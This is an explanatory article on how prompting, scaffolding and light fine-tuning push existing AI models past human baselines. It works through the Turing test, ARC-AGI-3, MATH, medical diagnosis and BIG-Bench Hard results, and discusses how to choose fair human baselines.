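# How prompting, scaffolding and light fine-tuning move existing AI models past human baselines, and how to date the crossing

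## What a human-range crossing is and how elicitation can cause one

Researchers often compare artificial intelligence with people by giving both the same test. An AI system makes a crossing each time its score first passes that of a stated group, and it may pass untrained people, then competent people, then experts. Most crossings follow the release of a new model, the trained network at the core of an AI system. Others happen without a new model, when someone writes better instructions for one that has been in use for months, connects it to tools and a memory, or trains it a little further at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Researchers usually call this elicitation, which means getting a trained model to show an ability it already has.

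### One model, two prompts

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses at the same time, a person and a machine, then chooses which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first circulated in 2025, ran 1,023 of these games with 284 people. The participants were 126 undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers on Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They took turns as interrogator and human witness and were matched at random, and each game lasted at most five minutes.

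GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, was the most relevant machine witness here. It played some games with a plain prompt and others with a persona prompt, a prompt being the text a model receives before it answers. The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. It also included the instructions given to the human players, a description of the interface and some recent news. The persona prompt added instructions to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and writes in slang.

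The table gives the share of games in which interrogators mistook the machine for the human. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time, so the human baseline is 50%. Llama 3.1 is a model from Meta, and ELIZA is a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, included to check that the interrogators were paying attention.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
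|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |

With the persona, interrogators in both groups picked GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than chance. With the plain prompt, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

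The 42% among Prolific workers is not statistically distinguishable from 50%, so the plain prompt clearly failed only with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts on seven models beforehand and kept the persona because it worked best. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and the researchers concede that people might have matched the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They later repeated the experiment with 15-minute games. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, and its successor GPT-5, with the same persona, won 59% of its games, only just significantly above chance.

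Jones and Bergen think a pass that needs a special prompt still counts, since every AI system needs some instruction and a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. They also grant that GPT-4.5, though told its goal, could not easily infer which behaviour would look human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said the models could appear humanlike but were perhaps less able to figure out what that would take. The crossing is real, but it is in the ability to imitate a human under direction, because the persona prompt told the models what part to play.

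### Baselines and ranges

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a test under specified conditions. The Turing test includes its own baseline, because each machine competes against a live opponent. For a written exam, someone has to choose whether the baseline is the average candidate or the average specialist, whether they can use reference books, and how long they get. A claim that AI has reached "human level" on a test means little until those choices are explicit.

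The human range is the span of scores from weak or untrained people to the best people on a task. *Range of human performance*, an index page by the research group AI Impacts, lists histories of how long AI took to cross that range in chess, Go, English draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A system can make many crossings within the range, and the first may come decades before the last on a task where amateurs and champions are far apart.

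### What training settles and what a user can still change

A language model is a network of simple units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pretraining, they run the network over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound and adjust the weights whenever it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on additional data to suit the model to a particular task or make it more useful in general. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the others. A program can check answers in mathematics and code, so rewarding them doesn't require a human judge.

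Nothing a user types after training changes a model's weights. A model is fixed across two tests if its weights do not change between them, even though much else can be adjusted.

Changing the wording of a prompt is the simplest way to improve a model's performance, as the persona shows. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few questions with their correct answers before the one they want answered. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) traces the technique's rise to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, when researchers found that a handful of examples in the prompt could often replace further training. With five examples, GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects on which experts would score an estimated 89.8%. That was far from a crossing, but GPT-3 was a general model that nobody had trained for the exam.

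Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Each line becomes part of the text the model works from next, so it can solve a problem in several steps when one isn't enough. At first users had to ask for this. Developers have since trained what are called reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought without being asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and invents a justification. A reasoning system tests a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle against each line, and correctly chooses the bean.

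A model may run inside a scaffold, which many sources call a harness. The scaffold is a program that supplies tools such as a web browser, keeps notes between steps, runs repeated attempts and determines when to stop. A model alone only turns text into text, so it needs a scaffold to open a file, run a test, read the error message and try again.

Light fine-tuning is a borderline case of elicitation because it alters the model's weights, if only slightly. It is further training that uses very little data or computing, or changes very few parameters, compared with the original training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) groups it with the other methods because it typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper reviews published results and estimates how much more training computing would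 have produced the same improvement. For most of the techniques it was more than five times as much, and for some more than twenty. Low cost does not prove that the ability was there beforehand, since a short course of training can also teach a new one.

### Several answers to one question

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. The two common ways to score a batch of tries can give scores that differ by more than the gap between the model's score and a human baseline.

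Majority voting grades only the most common final answer among several samples. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Kaliaperumal measured both on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, using one small fixed model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model solved 58 problems with a single answer and 62 with a majority vote over four, a gain that could easily be due to chance. At least one of the four answers was correct on 79 problems. If the human baseline were 70, the model would cross it under pass@4 but not under majority voting.

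The standard way to estimate pass@k comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex. For each problem the researchers draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. The score for the whole test is the average over its problems.

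Suppose a model answers a problem 10 times and gets it right twice, and k is 3. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to draw three of the ten answers, and C(8, 3) = 56 of those draws contain only wrong ones. The estimated chance that at least one of three answers is right is therefore 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. A simpler method uses the observed success rate of 0.2 to compute 1 − 0.8³, which gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased, and for k above 1 its estimates are too low on average.

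Achieving a pass@k score in practice requires an oracle, meaning a person or program that can pick the right answer out of the k attempts. Whether one is available depends on the task. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with one try each. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 programs per problem, at least one passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When they submitted only the program to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, the figure fell to 44.5%. A programmer who has the tests can use them to find the passing programs and reach 77.5%. An exam candidate submits one answer without an oracle, so comparing the candidate's mark with a model's pass@100 favours the model.

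### A score belongs to a model and a method

S(M, E) is the score of model M under elicitation method E, and h is the human baseline. A crossing is the first time S(M, E) exceeds h. It can happen because a developer trains a better model or because anyone with access to an existing model finds a better elicitation method. The elicitation gap is the difference between a fixed model's scores under one method and under a better one. For GPT-4.5 in the Turing test, the gap was 37 points.

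Published rankings usually give one score per model and leave out E. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, give an example from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which AI systems repair real software projects. Under one standard scaffold, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on top at 45.9%. Opus 4.5 scored 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model.

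That may be too strong as a general rule. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (September 2026) reports that on the older SWE-bench leaderboard, the median spread is 15.6 points for one model across different scaffolds and 12.0 points for one scaffold across different models. In a statistical fit that separates the two, however, the models span 47.9 points and the scaffolds 37.6. The scaffold's effect on model rankings also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, and its coefficient ranges from 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. The model still matters, but a score is an incomplete measurement unless it is reported with the method used to obtain it.

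A low score is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing. Gwern (2020), a pseudonymous writer and early heavy user of GPT-3, wrote that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." Gwern reported that in the great majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, another prompt or other settings eventually worked. In the notation above, a failure shows that S(M, E) is below h for one E, but doesn't establish what the score would be with untried methods. A researcher who tested GPT-4.5 only with the plain prompt and only on undergraduates would have found that it lost to people by a statistically significant margin. That finding would have been correct for GPT-4.5 with that prompt, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model lacked the ability.

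Gwern's rule needs two qualifications. A success proves that a model has an ability only if the model did not guess, had not seen the answers in training and was not given them in the prompt. With no limit on the prompt, any model that can copy text can pass any exam. Failures never prove that an ability is absent, but the failure of many strong methods that work on similar tasks is better evidence of absence than the failure of one.

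Each crossing of this kind raises three questions. The first is when it happened. GPT-4.5 had the same weights before anyone gave it the persona, so one can date its crossing to the games, to the prompt, or to the model's release. Choosing the release date is called backdating. The second is how much ability remains unelicited in models that people already use, which some writers call an overhang. The third is how to interpret crossing time, which is how long AI takes to go from one point in the human range to a higher one. If a persona prompt can cover part of that distance in an afternoon, crossing time depends on how hard people searched for the prompt and when they began, as well as on how fast models improve.

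## Choosing the human baseline and matching the tools

Each choice behind a human baseline, from the people tested to the statistic reported, can create a crossing or remove it.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games for testing AI, is a useful example because ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, has published much of its human data. Each game is a grid of coloured cells with no instructions. The player must experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win, then complete a series of increasingly hard levels. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game and about 20 minutes to finish it.

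### One group of players, several baselines

ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed all its levels. This standard resembles pass@k, with ten people in place of ten sampled answers, and it is much higher than the average person reaches. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 human plays of the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) ended in a complete solution. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

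For each level, the official baseline is instead the median number of actions used by the people who completed it. With an even number of finishers, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle counts, so the third-lowest count is the baseline whether four or five people finished. The technical report's term "upper-median best human" therefore refers to an ordinary finisher rather than an elite player. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player, but switched to the median because a lucky early choice could give one person an unusually low count.

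The score for AI systems is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the baseline for a level is b actions and the AI completes it in a actions, the level score is

(b / a)².

Suppose the median finisher needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20. The ratio is 0.5, which is squared to give a score of 25%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a score of 50% would be too generous for such wasteful play. An AI that needed only 8 actions would get (10/8)², or 156%, but ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* and the text of the technical report both cap the score for a level at 115%. The equation in the technical report caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132%. This is probably a mistake, since ARC Prize announced that the level cap was rising from 100% to 115%.

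A game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. It also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. An AI that finishes only the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Each level's baseline counts only people who completed that level. This matters most on the late levels, which fewer people reach and which carry the most weight. In bp35, two people completed the ninth and last level, and the slower of them set its baseline. That level makes up a fifth of the game's score.

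OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that a typical tester would score 48% on this scale, based on ARC Prize's gameplay logs. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but 48% is plausible given that most plays ended without a solution. The published logs cover the public games, and the private games used for official results are harder, so the average tester would probably score lower on those.

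The choice of human baseline can determine whether a model counts as having crossed it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under one of two scaffolds, above the average tester's 48% but well below the official baseline of 100%.

momom2, a pseudonymous online critic, calls the launch claim that humans could solve 100% of the games and AI less than 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measures to get a striking result. The objection to the headline is fair. The human figure records whether anyone on a panel finished, while the AI figure records how efficiently a single system played. The objection to the baseline itself, that it leaves out everyone who failed, is weaker. A player who never finishes a level has no action count for it, and the pace of people who do finish is a reasonable standard for competent play, as long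 as nobody mistakes it for the average person.

The average may understate what people can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, notes that researchers can underestimate people, just as they can underestimate models, by giving them too little time, poor tools or no reason to try. ARC Prize's testers may not have tried very hard. Their unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, far short of the time available, and solving a game added only $5 to a fee of more than $100. ARC Prize removed the sessions with the least effort, but some of the gap between 48% and 100% may still come from people giving up.

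A similar gap appeared on the first ARC benchmark, a set of static grid puzzles. According to *H-ARC* (2024), the average person solved 64.2% of the public evaluation tasks, but 790 of the 800 public tasks were each solved by at least one person within three attempts. A model scoring 80% would have beaten the average person but not the crowd's combined results. Reporting both an average and a best score, as researchers do for human raters on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, avoids much of the confusion. For the public ARC-AGI-3 games, *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) instead ranks each AI run among people's recorded first plays, then averages those ranks over the games. A ranking can include the people who failed, and readers can interpret it without knowing how ARC Prize weights levels.

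### Calculating tools and repeated attempts

The MATH benchmark, a set of 12,500 problems from school mathematics competitions, shows how tools can raise one model's score above those of several people in turn. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave 20 of the problems to each of six university students, who had one hour and had to do all calculations by hand.

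Two years later Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter with Code-based Self-Verification*, tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that could write and run programs while it worked on a problem. They then added a prompt telling it to check its answer with more code and to try again if the check failed. Finally, they sampled 16 solutions per problem and took a vote that gave more weight to answers that had passed the check. They compared their results with those of other AI systems, not people, but their scores are on the same scale as the human scores.

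| Score on MATH | Who or what | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Student who does not like mathematics | One hour, by hand |
| 42.2% | GPT-4 | No code |
| 50.4% | GPT-4 | Chain of thought |
| 65% | Student indifferent to mathematics | One hour, by hand |
| 69.7% | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | Runs its own programs |
| 70% | Student who likes mathematics | One hour, by hand |
| 73.5% | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | Also checks answers with code |
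| 75% | Student who likes mathematics | One hour, by hand |
| 84.3% | GPT-4 Code Interpreter | Also votes over 16 solutions |
| 90% | Student with a strong record in US contests | One hour, by hand |
| 90% | Three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad | One hour, by hand |

GPT-4 starts above one of the six students and ends above four, but the human scores in this table are too rough to support three separate crossings. Each problem is worth five points, and a student who can solve 70% of such problems could easily score anywhere from 50% to 90% on a given set of 20. Hendrycks and colleagues offered the figures only as a rough comparison.

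The difference in tools also affected the result. The gold medallist's only mistakes were small arithmetic errors of the kind a code interpreter prevents. The medallist might have scored 100% with a calculator, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an expert with enough time would. GPT-4's 50.4% with chain of thought is the closest comparison to students working by hand, and it beats only the student who disliked the subject.

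Part of the rise may not come from elicitation. Zhou and colleagues describe the Code Interpreter as an improved version of GPT-4, so the model's weights may have changed between the 42.2% and 69.7% results. The later gains, from 69.7% to 84.3%, come from prompting and voting with the same system. Zhou and colleagues also found that running code contributed to the score. Allowing a single block of code raised accuracy by 6.9 points over allowing none, and unlimited use raised it further. When they told the system to check its answers in words instead of code, accuracy fell slightly, to 69.3%.

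The vote introduced a mismatch in the number of attempts. The mismatch is mild because the system picks its own final answer without an oracle, and a student can also solve a problem twice and compare. But a student has an average of three minutes per problem, which is not enough time to write 16 full solutions.

ARC Prize gives a similar warning about its own games. In one experiment it let GPT-6 Astra run code, and for a maze game the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict patrol movements. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, and it treats the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. This matters because only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can rehearse a thousand moves in a simulation without lowering its score, whereas the testers had to rehearse theirs in their heads.

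Even without the interpreter, the model and the human testers work under different conditions. ARC Prize's plainer scaffold lets a model carry written notes from one turn to the next, which the testers could not do. But the testers remembered their earlier reasoning without notes, and they saw pictures while the model received each frame as text. Canaan and Togelius (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, reviewed contests between people and AI in games and concluded that no completely fair comparison exists. Researchers can still state the differences and ask which are large enough to change the result.

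### References, colleagues and time

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, found one of the widest reported gaps between AI and professionals. The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into an interactive test of medical diagnosis. A doctor or an AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case supplies only the information requested, and makes up a consistent result for any test the original case does not mention. Another model grades the diagnosis using a rubric written by physicians, and accepts it if treatment would be largely the same as for the true disease. The researchers also estimate the cost of the visits and tests.

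The MAI-DxO scaffold has a single model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, and another picks the tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the favoured diagnosis, a fourth objects to wasteful tests, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In the most accurate configuration, several panels work on the case independently and another panel chooses the final diagnosis.

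The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors attempted an average of 36 of the 56 most recent cases and spent about 12 minutes on each, with no time limit.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, average | 19.9% | $2,963 |
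| GPT-4o, simple prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, simple prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best doctor reached 41%. The AI scores cover all 304 cases, while the doctors' scores cover only the 56 recent ones. This difference does not explain the gap, because the AI systems did somewhat better on the recent cases than on the whole set.

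The scaffold did not cause this crossing. OpenAI's o3 was already almost 60 points ahead of the average doctor with a short, plain prompt, and even the older GPT-4o was ahead of the best doctor. A single MAI-DxO panel without a budget raised o3's accuracy only to 81.9%, which was not a statistically significant gain. The panel mainly reduced the cost of testing. Using several panels did improve accuracy significantly. The scaffold would have mattered to the crossing only if the human baseline had been around 80%.

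Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. They reasoned that a search might turn up the answers, since the cases are available online, and that the results of a doctor who consulted a language model would no longer measure human ability. These are good reasons to ban the open web and chatbots, but they could still have given the doctors an offline medical library that excluded the test cases, which would have been closer to normal practice.

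The doctors and the AI systems could all ask questions, order tests and diagnose, and neither group had a search tool. But a language model has absorbed a vast amount of medical text in training, while a general practitioner normally compensates for a narrower memory by looking things up, asking a colleague or referring the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether the right comparison is an individual doctor or a whole hospital. Their result is strong evidence that o3 diagnoses hard published cases better than a generalist working alone from memory, but it does not show how o3 would compare with a specialist or a hospital team. The cases included no healthy patients, so the study could not measure how often the AI would find a disease that was not there.

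FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, gave its human experts much more help. For *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) wrote 248 multiple-choice questions about details found in the body of recent scientific papers but not in their abstracts. Their scaffold, PaperQA2, searches for papers, summarises relevant passages, follows citations, and then answers or declines. The nine experts held or were studying for a doctorate in biology or a related science. They had up to a week for each batch of 20 to 40 questions and could use the internet and their institutions' journal subscriptions. They earned $3 to $12 per question, depending on how well they did.

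PaperQA2 beat the experts on precision but not on accuracy. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. PaperQA2 scored 66.0% and the experts 67.7%, a difference well within chance. Precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly. PaperQA2 scored 85.2% and the experts 73.8%, a statistically significant difference. PaperQA2 declined 21.9% of the questions, while the experts declined only about 8%, calculated from their two scores.

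The choice between the two measures depends on how heavily a reader would penalize wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining to answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. On these averages, PaperQA2 outscores the experts whenever c is more than about one seventh. For most scientific work the penalty should be far larger than that, so precision is probably the better measure and the crossing is a reasonable claim. The claim still rests on nine people, whose accuracy varied widely.

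Skarlinski and colleagues asked the human experts not to use AI tools, though they could not enforce this. They nevertheless describe the experts as working without any restrictions. Excluding AI tools makes sense for a human baseline, but it means the study did not test how experts would do with every tool they might normally use.

### Two fair comparisons

Researchers can defend two ways of matching people with AI, and each answers a different question.

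In an equal-conditions comparison, both sides get the same instructions, tools, time and number of attempts. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends this approach, with a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. It shows whether the model or the person is better at the task itself. If only one side has a calculator, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the calculator. The general public would be a poor sample for medical diagnosis, but specialists can also be compared with models under equal conditions. In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill in designing AI experiments, 24 experienced researchers had the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the models. They were also paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading. The best human attempt at each task served as the baseline.

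The alternative is to compare each side at its best. The AI gets its strongest scaffold, and people get the references, colleagues, time and pay that help them do good work. This answers practical questions, such as whether a hospital would get better diagnoses from the AI or from its staff. It also matters for safety, because a weak human baseline can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns. But a team can always add another specialist or another week, so the researcher has to set a budget or follow the ordinary practice of a profession.

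People's best tools now include AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build working AI applications, let human participants use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 and compared them with an agent based on the same model. The agent trailed the stronger of two human attempts on most tasks. This kind of comparison measures what a person adds to the model, so it cannot show when the model first passed unaided people.

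Many announcements of crossings follow neither approach and compare an AI that has tools with people who have none. The argument for doing so is that separating a model from a code interpreter it can call at any time may seem artificial, but by the same reasoning a doctor's reference books are part of the doctor's competence. The lopsided comparison is most useful when unaided people are the realistic alternative. Nori and colleagues give the example of clinicians in remote or poorly equipped places.

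If a new scaffold adds a tool that would also have helped the people who set the baseline, researchers need to measure the baseline again with that tool before crediting the model with crossing it. A prompt that tells the model to reason step by step doesn't require a new baseline, since people can already do that.

An unfair comparison leaves open whether models or people are ahead. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of claims about language tests, found no sound evidence that models had surpassed people, but also found the tests too flawed to show the opposite. GPT-4 with a code interpreter might have beaten most students with calculators, but neither of these two studies tested that.

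### A checklist for human baselines

Wei and colleagues examined the human baselines in AI evaluations in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) summarises the faults they found, including small or convenient samples, different questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. Before accepting a crossing, a reader should check for these and for mismatched conditions:

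- **People:** Who took the test, how many were there, and does the claim name that group or just "humans"?
- **Statistic:** Is the baseline an average, a median, a best score or the combined success of a panel? Does it include people who failed or gave up?
- **Questions:** Did both sides answer the same questions under the same marking scheme, including the same treatment of declined answers?
- **Conditions:** What tools, references, time and number of attempts did each side have?
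- **Effort:** Did the people have a good reason to try hard?
- **Uncertainty:** Is the gap larger than the margin of error in the human score as well as the model's?
- **Purpose:** Is the claim about ability under equal conditions or about the best result each side can produce, and does the study's design match it?

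## Testing whether a prompt alone moved the model past people

To show that a prompt caused a crossing, a researcher gives one fixed model the same questions under two prompts and compares both scores with the same human baseline. In terms of the score S(M, E), the result should be

S(M, E₁) < h < S(M, E₂),

where h is the human baseline and only the prompt changes between E₁ and E₂. Both gaps have to be larger than the margin of error. A prompt can produce a huge gain and still leave the model below people, and a trivial gain can lift a model over a baseline that it had nearly reached already. The two prompts should also contain the same number of examples, and the researcher should mark the answers in the same way.

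### BIG-Bench Hard

The best-known crossings of this kind come from chain-of-thought prompting on BIG-Bench Hard. Its parent benchmark, BIG-bench, has 204 tasks contributed by 450 authors. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues selected 23 of these tasks on which no published model result had beaten the average human rater. They include arithmetic, sorting words, following directions and detecting sarcasm. Each has up to 250 questions, for a total of 6,511, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The raters could search the internet, according to the news summary *Toward Next-Gen Language Models*.

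The model sees three solved examples of a task before each new question. In the answer-only prompt, each example is a question followed by its answer. The chain-of-thought prompt adds the working. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, print a pair for a task on Boolean logic, where the question is the value of "not ( ( not not True ) )":

- **Answer only:** False.
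- **Chain of thought (abridged):** Let's think step by step. Brackets come first, then "not", "and", "or". Let A = not not True. A = not (not True) = not False = True. Substituting A gives not True = False. So the answer is False.

With chain of thought, Google's PaLM outscored the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 17. *Reactor Mk.1 performances* (Dunham and Syahputra, 2024) repeats these figures from the original study. These successes can't all be credited to the prompt, because earlier models had failed these tasks, and a newer model or a second attempt might pass some of them without chain of thought.

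*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports scores for both prompts on every task, alongside those of the average and best human raters, which makes the matched comparison possible. The main model was OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a relative of GPT-3. The table shows seven of the tasks and the overall average, in percent.

| Task | Guessing | Average rater | Best rater | Answer only | Chain of thought |
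|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web of Lies (who is telling the truth) | 50 | 81 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| Navigate (do these steps lead back to the start) | 50 | 82 | 100 | 58 | 94 |
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 23 | 65 | 100 | 25 | 72 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 0 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 48 |
| Object Counting | 0 | 86 | 100 | 30 | 82 |
| Movie Recommendation | 25 | 61 | 90 | 85 | 81 |
| Causal Judgement | 50 | 70 | 100 | 64 | 64 |
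| All 23 tasks | 26 | 68 | 95 | 55 | 72 |

Text-davinci-003 beat the average rater on six tasks with answer-only prompts and on 15 with chain of thought, so the prompt accounts for nine crossings. On one of those nine tasks, completing sequences of brackets, the model beat the average rater by only two points, which could easily be chance. The size of the gain from chain of thought is a poor guide to whether the model passed people. On Object Counting, it added 52 points and the model still fell short of the average rater.

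Against the best rater, the count of 15 falls to one win and one tie. The tie was on Web of Lies and the win was on arithmetic, where even the best rater got only 25%. An adult with a pencil and some patience can solve the arithmetic questions, so the raters probably didn't try very hard, which would make that baseline too low. On most of the other tasks the best-rater baseline is too high to beat, since someone scored 100% on 18 of the 23 and a model can at best tie.

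The crossing also depended on what the examples contained. Li and colleagues tried taking the three examples from other tasks, so the examples showed the general style of reasoning but no method for the question at hand. Most of text-davinci-003's gain then disappeared. For comparison, the average rater scored 68%.

| Model | Same-task examples: answer only | Same-task examples: chain of thought | Other-task examples: answer only | Other-task examples: chain of thought |
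|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 55 | 72 | 50 | 55 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47 | 73 | 47 | 60 |
| GPT-4 | 69 | 88 | 67 | 81 |

The two older models passed the average rater only when the prompt spelled out a method for each task. Schaeffer and colleagues found evidence that such prompts weren't simply teaching the model the method. They rewrote the examples in the prompts so that the reasoning was nonsense but the final answers were right, claiming for instance that "not not True" means "not True" because English forbids double negatives. Codex, the only model they tested, gained nearly as much from the nonsense as from valid reasoning. They also found that the original prompts for three tasks already contained errors, such as giving 123 as the product of −61 and −3.

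The two findings are compatible. The invalid examples still came from the right task and showed how to break a question into parts and lay out the working. The older models seem to have needed that layout, but could supply most of the logic themselves. GPT-4 needed less help. It was about level with the average rater on answer-only prompts, and generic examples were enough to put it 13 points ahead.

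Leading models scored above 90% on BIG-Bench Hard by early 2025, so it is now of historical interest. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one and described flaws in the old test. Eight tasks had only two possible answers, and some had shortcuts. In a task on identifying shapes from drawing commands, for example, three "L" commands always meant a triangle. When the new test came out, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These averages are harmonic means, which give heavy weight to a model's worst tasks.

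### Why writing out the steps helps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each pass through the stack produces one new token. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains why the fixed number of layers limits a model that answers immediately. Each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, so with L layers, a calculation can have at most about L steps that depend on one another. A longer question gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

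A model that writes T tokens before answering makes T passes in sequence, and each pass takes in the tokens written so far and can build on them. The written text also works as memory. In Tracking Shuffled Objects, people swap items several times and the model has to say who ends up with what, so each swap depends on the result of the one before. Text-davinci-003 did barely better than guessing when it had to answer immediately. When it was allowed to write first, it could record who held what after each swap and read that before working out the next.

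Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, gives this idea a precise form. Without intermediate steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, with a number of components that grows no faster than some power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what extra steps add for an input of length n:

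- About log n steps add very little.
- A number of steps proportional to n lets a transformer simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates a fixed set of states. Tracking a fixed set of shuffled objects is a problem of this type.
- A number of steps that grows as a power of n lets it solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

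Merrill and Sabharwal rely on standard conjectures about complexity classes, and their positive results need a slightly modified transformer. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) uses a different method to prove a similar result, that T steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T components can solve.

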